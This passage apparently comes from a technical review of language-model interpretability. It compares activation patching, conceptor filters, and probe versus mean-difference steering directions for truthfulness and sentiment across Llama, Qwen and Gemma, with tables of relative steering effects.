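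It is less clear that the subspace represents the relation. A one-hot matrix for 34 relations has rank at most 34, so a subspace with 68 to 73 dimensions must reflect something more detailed in the target outputs. Layer 30 is also near the end of the model's 32 layers, where the activation may already contain the answer. Both prompts in the swaps between relations concerned the same entity, so a patch could have transferred the word "Paris" instead of the instruction to name a capital. Patching from a prompt about another country would distinguish these explanations, because the model should name the recipient country's capital if the subspace holds the relation and the donor country's capital if it holds the answer.

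Tang and colleagues note that patching can also steer a model without identifying the subspace the model normally uses. For example, a direction may combine two components, one that varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but normally stays constant. Patching along this direction would change the output, even though neither component normally carries the concept to the output.

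### Steering with covariance-adjusted directions

Steering adds a vector to an activation while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a concept in its output. The simplest choice is the difference between class means, δ. The distinction between reading with w and moving along δ suggests that δ should also steer more precisely than a probe direction or a covariance-adjusted δ. Many researchers nevertheless reuse a probe direction, and some adjust δ for the within-class covariance, on the theory that a direction with less irrelevant variation should steer more precisely.

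*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* compares these choices for its seven traits and three models. It computes a Fisher direction with shrinkage, gives it the same length as δ and uses it to suppress the trait. The score is the reduction in the trait, as rated by another language model, multiplied by a rating of the response's coherence. The Fisher direction scored better than δ in 2 of 21 combinations of model and trait. The paper also tests the direction with the highest ratio of variance for one trait to variance for the others. This direction beat δ in 1 of 14 combinations, where its score was still negative (−17.70, against −20.04 for δ), which means the trait became stronger.

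The study's main experiment concerns a different use of covariance. A conceptor is a soft filter, C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R is the covariance of activations for one trait. The intervention replaces an activation h with

m + β(I − C)(h − m),

where m is the trait's mean activation and β is a gain. The filter is supposed to suppress directions in which the trait's activations vary. To test its contribution, the study repeated the intervention with C set to zero and everything else unchanged. Across 12 combinations of model and trait, the filter changed the average trait rating by between −4.75 and 5.25 points out of 100, and every 95% interval included zero. With the chosen settings (α = 0.05 and β = 2), the complete intervention actually amplified deviations from m in every direction. Some intervals were wide enough to allow a meaningful effect, but a comparison with the unmodified model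 alone could easily have credited the covariance filter with changes that the mean and the gain produced.

### From the mean difference to the full discriminant

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied the covariance adjustment on a continuous scale. They used the unit-length Fisher direction w_μ with ridge μ, for values of μ from τ/1000 to 1000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. Setting μ = τ corresponds to a shrinkage weight of one half. They also included δ, whose direction w_μ approaches as μ grows, for a total of 14 directions.

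They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on two concepts, using one layer slightly before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they used questions with true and false answers and measured steering by the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses and measured the change in the odds of positive words relative to negative ones.

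A direction can appear to steer well because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each intervention changed next-word probabilities on 200 neutral sentences, and compared directions at strengths where this change was equal. The table gives steering effects relative to that of δ. For the last two columns, they chose the best direction on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

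| Concept and model | Best μ for probing | Best μ for steering | Effect at μ = τ | Chosen direction, original texts | Chosen direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
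| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference, δ, than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while δ had only 0.60 to 0.89. Repeating the experiment at ten depths gave the same order in 59 of the 60 combinations of case and depth. The order also held when the best steering direction was measured at side effects from a quarter to four times the original level.

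Whether a moderate adjustment steers better than δ is less certain. The sentiment gains of 27% to 56% came from an experiment in which the probe read the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt contained only 24 words and a closing phrase. When the probe also read the steering prompt, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. This change also shortened the reviews used to estimate the sentiment directions, so the position of the text may not be the only reason the gains fell. Gemma's large gain for truthfulness in the matched experiment is mostly due to a weaker δ, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 after an instruction was removed from the prompt.

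### How well the reading-direction argument explains steering

If only movement along δ affects the concept, adding a vector of length a in direction w_μ should have an effect proportional to a cos(w_μ, δ). Relative to steering with δ at the same side effect, the predicted effect is

(a_μ / a_δ) cos(w_μ, δ),

where a_μ and a_δ are the strengths that produce that side effect.

At the probing end of the family, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46. The probing directions disrupted neutral text less, so Sadeghi and Becker could apply them 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly, but this did not make up for the low cosine. For truthfulness in Llama, the formula predicted relative effects of 0.38 at τ and 0.96 at 100τ, and they measured 0.21 and 1.00. In Qwen, it predicted 0.33 and 1.11, and they measured 0.25 and 1.12.

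Over all 14 directions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.91 to 1.00. But two smooth curves that both rise from the probing end will correlate strongly, so the errors in predicted size are more informative. For sentiment in Qwen at 100τ, the formula predicted 1.19 and Sadeghi and Becker measured 1.51, so components perpendicular to δ must also have affected the output. The formula underestimated most of the effects in Gemma. For truthfulness at τ, it predicted 0.33 and the measured effect was 0.64. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's δ that neither separates the classes nor steers the model. The argument therefore explains why strong covariance adjustment usually weakens steering, but it doesn't fully account for the effect of every direction.

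It may also explain why the two studies reach different conclusions about covariance adjustment. The conceptor study gave all directions the same length, so if only the component along δ matters, turning away from δ could only weaken the effect. Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect constant, so a slightly adjusted direction that disrupted other text less could be applied more strongly and have a larger effect.

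The amount of shrinkage probably differed as well. The conceptor study used Oracle Approximating Shrinkage with 100 examples per class. For 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the earlier calculation gave shrinkage weights of 0.10 to 0.87, depending on the effective number of dimensions. These weights correspond to μ between about 0.1τ and 7τ. This range is closer to the values that gave Sadeghi and Becker's best probing directions than to those that gave their best steering directions, which were 10τ to 316τ. A formula designed to estimate a covariance accurately may therefore give a good probe but a poor steering direction.

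Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions, and these results followed the pattern less closely. Among questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, δ increased the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect increased it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The best probing direction increased it by less than δ in Llama (32 points), but by about as much in Qwen (28) and Gemma (18).

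Reading and steering also differ when directions are transferred from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so they applied the source-to-target map to it. A probe assigns a score to an activation, so they applied the transpose of the target-to-source map, which lets the source model's probe score the target's activations. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUC above chance. Transferred steering vectors, computed as mean differences, kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, and less than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases. These percentages measure different things, and AUC's ceiling near 1 raises the probes' figures. On the d′ scale, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and still kept more than the steering vectors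 in 9 of the 12 cases.
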